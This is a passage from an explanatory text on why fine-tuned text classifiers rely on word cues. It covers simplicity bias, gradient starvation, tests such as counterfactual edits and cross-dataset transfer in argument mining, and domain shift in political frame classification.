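| Push from each of the 900 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Push from each of the 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Net push on the cue's weight | 400 | 0 |
| Net push on the harder feature's weight | 50 | 18 |

The 900 articles now supply little signal because the classifier already gets them right. Each exception's push is nine times as large as an ordinary article's, but there are so few exceptions that they contribute only 9 of the remaining 18. If each update moves the weights by the average push, the cue's weight reaches 2.0 after about 20 updates, while the harder feature needs about 1,000 updates to outweigh the cue in the exceptions. If training stops before then, the classifier gets all 100 exceptions wrong.

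The outcome depends heavily on the factor of 0.1, and also on the exceptions. If the harder feature were as prominent as the word, its initial push would be 500, compared with 400 for the cue, and the classifier would get the exceptions right from the first update. If "wages" agreed with the label in all 1,000 articles, the harder feature's contribution to the score would stay at 1 percent of the cue's, however long training lasted.

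A neural network differs from this example in two ways, with opposite effects. It can change its internal representation during training and make the harder feature more prominent. It can also memorise the 100 exceptions, for instance by their rare words, and then they too stop pushing it towards the harder feature. Because annotators disagree about frames, even the right feature won't match all 1,000 labels, which reduces its advantage over the cue.

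### What researchers have proved

Several groups have derived parts of this process mathematically. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition very close to the first step of the example. If a spurious feature has strength β_s and agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, and the core feature has strength β_c, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first when

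β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

In the example, the left side is 1 × 0.8 and the right side is 0.1.

Researchers call the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely using artificial data in which each feature is a single number. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the two classes, and complex if separating them takes several cut-offs because the classes alternate along the number line. The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple and one slightly more complex feature, learns to rely almost entirely on the simple one, even though both predict the label perfectly. In experiments, larger networks did the same even when 249 complex features were available.

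One test by Shah and colleagues resembles the case of the 900 articles. The simple feature was right 95 percent of the time and each complex feature was always right. They had checked that the networks could learn the complex features to 100 percent accuracy when the simple one was absent. When it was present, test accuracy stayed at about 95 percent, and scrambling the complex features showed that the networks were not using them. Yet training accuracy was between 98 and 99.9 percent, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions some other way, presumably by memorising them, and had therefore overfitted in both senses.

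This fading of the signal is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur together in some examples. The proof covers two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss (the −ln p above), and it approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, which suits extremely wide networks.

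The best-known test by Pezeshki and colleagues uses images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is below five. They coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80 to 90 percent of the time in training and 10 percent of the time in testing. An ordinary network scored 91 percent on the training images and 24 percent on the test images, while one trained on grey images scored 73 percent on the test. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and any method that minimises training error would use it. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful when the test data share the strong feature, because ignoring weaker features protects against ordinary overfitting. That may be one reason why classifiers that rely on cues look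 so good in-domain.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks without such complications. In these tasks, the right feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear rule can use it, so a classifier doesn't need the cue. The paper finds that the classifier may still rely on the cue, for either of two reasons.

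One is the slow correction in the worked example, which they call a statistical skew. Early updates build up the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is now the share of examples that fit the cue, and later updates undo this very slowly. For linear classifiers, they proved that the cue's influence relative to the right feature declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the time, for example from a thousand updates to a million. To check this in neural networks, they took images in which a cue was uninformative and duplicated the ones that fitted it until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, even though the copies contained nothing new.

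The other reason, a geometric skew, applies even with unlimited training time. A classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples than to separate few, because a larger set includes more cases that are hard to separate. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Using the cue for 900 examples and fitting only the 100 exceptions another way can take smaller weights than using the right feature for all 1,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and found matching behaviour in neural networks trained on images.

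*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why dataset size matters. The paper models a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state the rule and to correct its errors. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per example to correct. With 1,000 examples, the network therefore prefers a perfect rule only if stating it takes fewer than about 470 bits more than stating the cue. With 10,000 examples, the limit rises to about 4,700. By this account, small corpora favour word cues because a rule about frames takes more extra bits to state than it saves in correcting errors.

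More training data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues predict that, with enough examples, a network will learn complicated cues that reveal which source a text or image came from, and then predict the label that is usual for that source. A frame classifier might recognise a newspaper by its style and guess the paper's usual frame. They tested the theory on coloured digits with hidden watermarks, so applying it to text is an extrapolation.

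### How much of this holds for text

Most of this research uses images, partly because features are hard to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition. The simple and complex features of a coloured digit are obvious. In a news article, it is easy to define a feature such as the word "wages" but hard to define one such as "treats the issue as a matter of money".

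Before fine-tuning begins, pretraining has already made some properties of a text more prominent than others in an encoder's representations, which corresponds to setting the factor of 0.1. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) calls this prominence extractability and tests whether it predicts which cues a model uses. The measurement method comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). A researcher trains a classifier to detect a feature from the model's representations, then counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the classifier's predictions. If the classifier learns quickly and accurately, the count is low and the feature is easy to extract.

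Lovering and colleagues generated 20 sets of English sentences, each with a grammatical rule that determined the label and a cue that accompanied it. In one set, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain one, but the second is ungrammatical because "not" is in the wrong part of the sentence to allow "ever". The researchers varied the share of training sentences that had the cue but broke the rule, from none to half.

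The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer of these counterexamples a model needed to follow the rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models followed it even if the training data contained no counterexamples. This is the best evidence that the difficulty of extracting the right feature matters for text, but the sentences came from templates, and Lovering and colleagues say that their correlational result doesn't show that extractability is the cause. They also didn't study anything as diffuse as a frame.

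They were trying to explain a failure on ordinary text that closely matches the worked example. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, 90 percent of the training pairs with heavy word overlap were labelled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. BERT, fine-tuned on these pairs, treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge". Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90 percent accuracy. BERT had this information, and the other 10 percent of the overlapping pairs were enough to show that overlap was unreliable, but fine-tuning had not made the model use either.

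A text classifier can also pick up a cue from very few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name always accompanied praise and another always accompanied criticism. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of these reviews. When the names appeared in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, adding the misleading name to test reviews cut accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 1 percent, the model misclassified almost every test review with a misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in 0.1 percent of the training reviews and accompanied the expected label in only 80 percent of those.

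Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how a name changed the output. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, responded strongly to the names and pushed the result towards a label without drawing on the rest of the review. Copying this pathway's activity from a review with the misleading name into one with a neutral name reproduced 57 to 69 percent of the effect. The experiment examined the model only after training, so it doesn't establish that learning the names reduced the gradient available for learning other features.

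Some evidence from language data suggests that models learn simple patterns before complex ones. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made altered copies of a text collection that preserved interactions among only a limited number of words at a time. They found that transformers stop improving on interactions among few words while they are still learning those among many. However, these transformers were learning to predict text, not to assign labels. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI research should study the course of training, raises the possibility that models instead prefer frequent patterns, which in natural data also tend to be simple. Word cues are usually both simple and frequent, so the two explanations predict much the same behaviour in a frame classifier.

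*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of the mechanism in simplified settings. It analyses a stripped-down transformer that performs linear regression and finds that the model learns the most prominent feature first, then the next. In its equations, a feature half as strong takes about four times as long to learn from the same small starting weight. The paper also reports that repeating the examples a smaller model had learned late improved the accuracy of real language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems, by up to 18 percent in relative terms. This fits the idea that easy examples crowd out hard ones, but results on mathematics problems may not carry over to newspaper articles.

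Simplicity bias also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two algorithms on digit images with a spurious pixel. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. Pretraining matters too. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in hidden words reduces reliance on single-word cues, because the model learns to infer a missing word from the more dependable words around it. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the same MNLI pairs. Both relied on six of the spurious patterns tested, including word overlap, but three others affected only BERT. So the training data alone don't determine which cues a classifier will use.

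## Tests of whether a classifier depends on word cues

Researchers have to test a classifier after training to find out which cues it relies on. They use four kinds of test, illustrated here with a frame classifier and the sentence "Illegal workers depress wages".

| Test | Example | Result that suggests a cue | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete part of the input | Keep only "illegal" and "wages" | The classifier does as well as before | The remaining words are real evidence |
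| Attribute the prediction to words | Score each word's contribution | "Illegal" gets the highest score | The scoring method is unreliable |
| Edit the cue but keep the label | Replace "illegal" with "undocumented" | The predicted frame changes | The edit changed something else as well |
| Use another dataset | Try articles on gun control | Accuracy falls | The new texts are harder, or their annotators used other definitions |

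### Deleting parts of the input

One version of the deletion test removes text that a person would need to choose the right label. In natural language inference (NLI), the task that the SNLI and MNLI datasets cover, each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis. The label describes how the two relate, so nobody should be able to choose it from the hypothesis alone. Yet a classifier that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI beat the majority-class baseline by 35 percentage points, because the crowd workers who wrote them had left clues to the label in their wording.

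Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a classifier given both sentences may not use the same clues as one given only the hypothesis. A person who had to learn the task from hypotheses alone would have to use those clues, but might learn it properly from complete pairs. Their RoBERTa classifier reached 70 percent accuracy on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with both sentences. It must have used the premise for some of the difference, but the scores don't show how it got the other 70 percent right.

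In one test, researchers took test pairs that were likely to contain clues to the correct label and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis said she was riding it in a desert. The researchers changed the premise's setting to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get every edited pair wrong.

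RoBERTa got about 73 percent of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, and about 75 percent of another 300 examples from a related task. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but their own breakdown shows only 42 percent when the edit turned a "neither" pair into an entailment. So the classifier used the premise in most cases, but may still have relied on the hypothesis for that type of edit.

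A high score on partial input is a warning sign, but not proof, that a classifier trained on complete inputs relies on clues in that part of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers several tasks and datasets and finds that some classifiers trained on complete inputs do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. The same caution applies to framing. If a classifier trained only on the nouns in each article scored well, then nouns predict frames in that corpus, but a classifier trained on whole articles might not rely on them.

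### Attributing a prediction to words

Attribution methods score each word by how much it contributed to a prediction. This is easy for a linear classifier, where deleting a word changes the score by that word's weight. In an encoder, a word's effect depends on the other words, so it has no single weight.

Researchers have several ways to approximate one. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when the word's vector changes slightly. Some methods use only the size of the gradient, while others multiply it by the vector:

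contribution of word i = (gradient of the score with respect to x_i) · x_i

Here x_i is the word's vector, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Gradients can be close to zero when a classifier already gives one label a probability near 1, so a method called integrated gradients averages them over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. LIME, another popular method, hides random sets of words, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear classifier to the results.

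These methods can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them on a BERT sentiment classifier, using a sentence that contained the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on names could get either answer, depending on the method.

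Bastings and colleagues planted cues in training data to find out which attribution methods to trust. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of some examples and labeled each copy according to its tokens. In some datasets one token decided the label, and in others the label depended on two tokens appearing together or in a certain order. The copies made the training data 20 percent larger. Classifiers trained on this mixture were at least 99.7 percent accurate on test examples whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate. The classifiers trained on the mixture must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

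Some of the most popular settings for attribution methods did badly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Seemingly minor choices, such as how to combine the entries of a gradient into one number, also affected the results. An attribution result is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has tested the method on the same kind of classifier.

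Real cues are also more complex than planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT learned to largely ignore the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The cue is the whole phrase, since a reader can learn little about a film from "3" alone. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words, and a frame may depend on far more words than that.

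Even a perfect attribution method would show only which words a classifier uses, and not whether relying on them is a mistake. If "wages" ranks first in an article labeled Economic, a human coder might have highlighted it too. Wessel and Horych (2024) concluded that media bias classifiers often rely on spurious cues, but this is hard to establish from highlighted words because a loaded word is sometimes what makes a sentence biased.

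### Editing the cue and keeping the label

A counterfactual test changes the cue without changing the correct label. If replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" in the example sentence lowers the probability of Legality, the classifier was responding to "illegal". The test takes Eisenstein's question about edits, applies it to the classifier's output, and compares the answer with the correct label.

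*UNMASK* automates the procedure. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. From 5,000 MNLI pairs it produced 625 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty programs, then kept the ten patterns that ranked highest among those with a clear statistical link to a label. They measured the link by the odds ratio:

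odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) / (odds of the label without it)

The odds are the probability of the label divided by the probability of any other label. The ratio is 2.86 for the contradiction label and negation words in the hypothesis. This number describes the dataset, so it would be the same if the classifier had never learned to use negation.

GPT-4o therefore rewrites examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. The researchers then measure how the edit changes the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern:

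Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A pattern counts as used if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The results were the same in all three training runs. Five of the ten patterns appear here.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
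|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

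*UNMASK* cites the last row as evidence that a classifier may ignore a strong correlation. The evidence is weak because the test had only 27 usable pairs, and *UNMASK* estimates its chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at about one in three. The average drop was about the same as for negation words, which had 421 pairs. The fourth row is better evidence. Editing the same 78 pairs clearly lowered BERT's probability for contradiction but barely changed RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same data.

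An edit can fail to remove the cue. In one MNLI hypothesis, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" how to build it. GPT-4o rewrote this so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The program's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it recorded the negation as removed. A classifier that responds to negation in general could still use "cannot", and the test would then underestimate the classifier's reliance on the cue.

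Other flaws exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so Δp may include the effect of more than one. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that six had not clearly kept the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Even a good classifier should be less confident of a contradiction after that change.

### When the cue is part of what the label means

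For sentiment, the counterfactual test found no word whose removal significantly changed the predicted probability. *UNMASK* applied the test to BERT on two collections of film reviews, using words such as "terrible" and "excellent", whose odds ratios averaged about 5. Five words in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough reviews to test. Removing them changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. These results come from one model and one training run.

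*UNMASK* explains that these words aren't shortcuts because they express what the label measures. That is a good reason not to call them spurious, but it doesn't explain why removing them had no effect. A more likely reason is that the edited review had to stay negative, so it still had to express the writer's opinion in other words. BERT could pass this test even if it depended entirely on sentiment words as a group. A frame classifier would probably pass in the same way if someone replaced "wages" with "pay".

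The results for toxicity were very different. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, both classifiers used all ten patterns that the pipeline found. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points in one training run, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. A comment isn't toxic just because it mentions Muslims, so the dependence on religious words is a fault. But insults indicate toxicity in roughly the way "terrible" indicates a negative review, so by the reasoning *UNMASK* uses for sentiment, they should not count as spurious. Removing "idiot" probably also makes the comment milder, even if it stays over the threshold for toxic. The counterfactual test is the most direct of the four, but it depends on a person's judgement about what the edit should leave unchanged.

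### Whether removing the cues helps

*UNMASK* also uses its programs to reduce a classifier's dependence on the cues. The programs sort training examples by label and by whether each pattern is present, a step that normally requires human annotation. The researchers then draw equal numbers of examples from each group and compare several methods of retraining.

For NLI, the methods were tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose classifiers that mistake word overlap for entailment. The best method reweighted the examples and combined the classifier with a simple model that saw only the cues, so that the classifier gained less from learning them. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5 to 78.6 percent. BERT still failed on most of the hard pairs. When the hypothesis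 repeated a stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, BERT's accuracy rose only from 1 to 19 percent.

On CivilComments, classifiers were scored by their accuracy on the group where they did worst, out of 16 groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on the balanced groups, raised this accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 percent for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers reached 70.1 percent with groups labelled by hand, so the programs seem to be an adequate substitute for hand labelling.

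The counterfactual test's own contribution to these gains is less clear. Dropping the one CivilComments pattern that failed a stricter version of the test improved BERT by 1.2 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Reducing dependence on the known cues also didn't reliably improve performance elsewhere. A version of deep feature reweighting that retrains all of BERT cut the average effect of the confirmed cues by 62 percent and scored 56.8 percent on HANS. Combining BERT with the cue-only model, without the reweighting, cut the effect by only 52 percent, with large differences between runs, but scored 63.8 percent. *UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit in a short program, so it could miss shortcuts based on topic or style.

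### Seventeen argument datasets

Testing a classifier on another dataset doesn't require guessing the cue in advance. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) reports a large test of this kind for argument detection. It reviews 52 papers with datasets and selects 17 datasets that label sentences or tweets as arguments or not. The texts include student essays, medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, company earnings calls and US presidential debates. The study draws 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each dataset and uses 60 percent of them for training.

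They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and WRAP, an encoder with extra pretraining to recognise statements that draw an inference. They trained each encoder on each of the 17 datasets separately and tested it on all 17, which gave 17 in-domain scores and 272 transfer scores per encoder. They ran the whole experiment three times with different samples.

With the best encoder for each combination, macro F1 averaged 0.79 in-domain. Of the transfers, 97 percent scored below that average, but so did about half of the in-domain tests. The drop is clearer at 0.65, because 62 percent of transfers scored below that level and no in-domain test did. Eight percent of transfers scored below 0.5, which is about chance level for balanced classes.

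A few transfers worked well. BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on other scientific literature, compared with an in-domain best of 0.89. WRAP averaged 0.75 on TACO, a collection of tweets, after training on each of the other datasets. But two of the three researchers had developed WRAP for Twitter and had also built TACO, so this result probably isn't typical.

Training on 16 datasets together and testing on the seventeenth gave better results. The table shows the average macro F1 for each set-up, both on the original sentences and with function words removed, as discussed below.

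| Encoder | Trained on one dataset | Same, function words removed | Trained on 16 datasets | Same, function words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The averages for training on one dataset include the 17 in-domain scores, so the real gain from joint training is slightly larger than it looks. The gain may come from more varied text, which should make the cues of any one dataset less useful, or from having many more examples. Even with joint training, every encoder did worse on every dataset than the best encoder trained on that dataset.

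### What removing function words shows

To investigate what classifiers with low transfer scores had learned instead of arguments, Feger and colleagues removed stop words, function words, discourse markers such as "because", and punctuation, which make up about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". They reasoned that this destroys the structure of an argument and leaves mostly its topic. When the models were trained on a single dataset, the average scores of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa changed by at most 0.02, and that of WRAP fell by 0.05. Feger and colleagues concluded that the three standard encoders rely on shortcuts tied to content words rather than on how arguments are constructed.

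The evidence for this is weaker than the small changes suggest. Most of the tests behind these averages were transfers, and the averages were already between 0.56 and 0.61, so they had little room to fall towards 0.5. In-domain scores had more room, and the best score for each dataset fell by 0.07 on average, so the encoders did make some use of function words on familiar text. It is also unclear from the description of the experiment whether the encoders were trained on stripped sentences or only tested on them. If they were trained on them, the result would show, like a hypothesis-only classifier, that content words are enough to predict the labels, but it wouldn't show that an encoder trained on full sentences ignores the other words.

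Content words can also be good evidence of an argument. One sentence in the data begins "We chose MySQL over PostgreSQL primarily because it scales better". Without its function words, it would read roughly "chose MySQL PostgreSQL primarily scales better", and a reader could still guess that someone is giving a reason for a choice. Feger and colleagues acknowledge that implicit arguments, which lack markers like "because", probably depend on topic and content. They assumed these are rare in their data and did not analyse them separately.

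In AEC, a collection of online debates, the function words are themselves the shortcut. The labels depend on five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best encoder scored 0.96 on AEC, the highest in-domain result, but the four encoders scored between 0.51 and 0.59 after function words were removed. Encoders trained on AEC never scored above 0.63 on any other dataset, although the reasoning behind the deletion test implies that they learned more about the structure of arguments from AEC than from any other dataset. Neither a word's part of speech nor its odds ratio is enough to determine whether it is a shortcut.

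### The same tweets under three definitions

Feger and colleagues also concede that the 17 datasets don't share a definition of an argument. Eleven of them label claims, but some define a claim as a stance on an issue and others as a conclusion. Another counts only evidence or reasoning for or against a topic, and another covers comparisons between products or technologies. As with the datasets of abusive language, such differences alone would lower the transfer scores. The imbalance in the errors fits this explanation. Averaged over the encoders, 22 percent of test sentences were arguments that the classifier missed, and 13 percent were other sentences that it mistook for arguments.

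Touché's shared task *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) made it possible to partly separate the effect of how an argument is defined from the effect of the text. It gave teams ten of the 17 datasets for training and tested their systems on 340 new items from TACO. Each item had three labels, one under TACO's own guidelines and one each under the guidelines for two of the training datasets, student essays and presidential debates. Two teams each fine-tuned a single model, RoBERTa in one case and the larger Mistral-7B in the other, and gave it information about the guidelines. A third team used GPT-5.2 with a pipeline that extracted context for each sentence.

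| Test text and guidelines | RoBERTa | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, essay guidelines | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Tweets, essay guidelines | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Debates, debate guidelines | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, debate guidelines | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Tweets, TACO guidelines | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Under the essay guidelines, the fine-tuned RoBERTa and Mistral-7B models scored 0.09 and 0.17 lower on tweets than on essays. Under the debate guidelines, they scored 0.09 and 0.11 lower on tweets than on debates. Because the guidelines stayed the same within each comparison, a change of definition can't be the main reason for the drops, unless the annotators applied the guidelines very differently to tweets. The tweets don't seem to be harder in general either, because the GPT-5.2 pipeline scored higher on them than on the essays or debates. The remaining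 explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned something about essays and debates that didn't hold for tweets, though the scores don't show whether it was individual words, style or something else. Both models scored at least a further 0.07 lower on the same tweets under TACO's guidelines, which they weren't trained on.

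## Kinds of domain shift and what each does to frame classifiers

When a classifier trained on student essays is used on tweets, the wording is different, arguments may be rarer, and the people who labelled the tweets may have had another idea of what an argument is. Any of these changes can lower its score. Researchers separate them by writing X for a text, Y for its label and P for how often something occurs in a domain. There are two ways to break down how often a text and a label occur together:

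P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the text.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Framing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the texts | The label that each text deserves | Forum posts express the same frames as news articles in other words |
| Label shift | P(Y), the proportions of the labels | How texts with a given label read | A new outlet runs the same sort of economic stories, but fewer of them |
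| Concept shift | The label that a given text deserves | Possibly everything else | One project codes "Illegal workers depress wages" as Economic, another as Capacity and resources |

For a classifier that relies on a word cue, covariate shift can look like concept shift. Let c be the presence of a cue such as "wages". The probability of a label given the cue is an average over all the texts x that contain it:

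P(Y | c) = sum over x of P(x | c) × P(Y | x)

Suppose 90 percent of the articles containing "wages" in one newspaper are about pay in general, so their correct label is Economic, and the rest describe the hard lives of particular workers, so theirs is Quality of life. In another newspaper the split is even. An article's correct label doesn't depend on which newspaper printed it, so the concept hasn't changed. But the probability of Economic given "wages" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and a classifier that relies on the word will be wrong much more often. A classifier that had learned to use the whole article would do equally well on both newspapers.

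### Holding out an issue

In *Predicting Political Frames Across Policy Issues and Contexts*, Khanehzar, Turpin and Mikolajczak (2019) tested how well fine-tuned encoders perform under such moves. To their knowledge, earlier researchers had reported primary-frame accuracy on the Media Frames Corpus only for immigration, where the best result was 58.4 percent.

The four designs vary whether the training articles cover the test issue or only other issues, and whether the test texts are US news articles or Australian parliamentary speeches. The table gives accuracy in percent for three encoders (XLNet is a contemporary of RoBERTa) and the majority-class baseline.

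| Test texts | Training articles | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US news, same-sex marriage | Same issue | 72.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 27.9 |
| US news, same-sex marriage | Other issues | 69.0 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 27.9 |
| US news, immigration | Same issue | 65.8 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 16.3 |
| US news, immigration | Other issues | 55.5 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 16.3 |
| Australian speeches, same-sex marriage | Same issue | 43 | 46 | 47 | 35 |
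| Australian speeches, same-sex marriage | Other issues | 41 | 43 | 40 | 35 |

On US news, RoBERTa lost 3.5 points of accuracy on same-sex marriage when that issue was missing from its training data, and 10.3 points on immigration when that issue was missing. Three simpler methods lost about as much. RoBERTa did worse despite having far more training data. For the test on same-sex marriage, the other issues supplied 19,226 articles, compared with about 3,900 when it trained on that issue alone. The gap would probably have been wider with equal amounts of data.

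### What label shift does to a cue

Crime and punishment is the primary frame of 20 of the 4,356 articles on same-sex marriage (0.5 percent) and 803 of the 5,933 on immigration (13.5 percent). The same word is therefore much weaker evidence of the frame in one set than in the other. Suppose that "arrested" is five times as likely to appear in an article with this frame as in an article without it. This number, 5, is the word's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says that

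odds of the frame given the word = odds of the frame × likelihood ratio

For same-sex marriage, the odds of the frame are 20 to 4,336, or 0.0046. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.023, a probability of about 2 percent. For immigration, the odds are 803 to 5,130, or 0.157. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.78, a probability of about 44 percent.

Suppose the word appears in half of all crime articles and a tenth of the others. In a thousand immigration articles, about 68 crime articles and 86 others would contain it, so an article with the word would have a 44 percent chance of being a crime article. In a thousand articles on same-sex marriage, the counts would be about 2 and 100. With fifteen frames to choose from, 44 percent is often the highest probability, so a classifier trained on immigration could mislabel many of those 100 articles as crime.

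If the likelihood ratio is the same in both domains, a researcher can correct the classifier simply by replacing the frame's odds in the old domain with its odds in the new one. But this requires knowing how common the frame is in the new domain, which is often what the researcher is using the classifier to measure.

The repair also fails for a frame that the source domain lacks. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) labelled 100 US news articles on climate change from outlets of different political leanings. Most articles from right-leaning outlets opposed efforts to resolve the crisis and told an individualistic story, in which people reject outside control. Neither feature appeared in any article from left or centre-left outlets. A classifier trained only on articles from those outlets would have no examples of either feature, so there would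 be no old probability to rescale.

Label shift doesn't seem to explain most of the accuracy the encoders lost on new issues. Based on the counts Khanehzar and colleagues published, about 32 percent of the articles on same-sex marriage would need a different frame for their mix of frames to match that of the other issues. For immigration the figure is only 20 percent, yet accuracy fell three times as far as it did for same-sex marriage.

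The direction of the shift may matter more than its size. Political and Legality together account for 55 percent of the articles on same-sex marriage and are also the two most common frames in the other issues, so the encoders were trained on many examples of them. On immigration, the two frames account for 32 percent of the articles. Capacity and resources had few training examples, because 210 of its 249 articles in the corpus are about immigration and holding that issue out left only 39. Even so, errors on those 210 articles could explain at most 3.5 of the 10.3 points.

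Much of the remaining loss presumably comes from changes in wording within each frame. A crime story about smuggling migrants across a border shares few words with one about an execution or a school shooting. The likelihood ratios therefore change along with the proportions of the frames, so the change of domain is not pure label shift.

### From American news to Australian speeches

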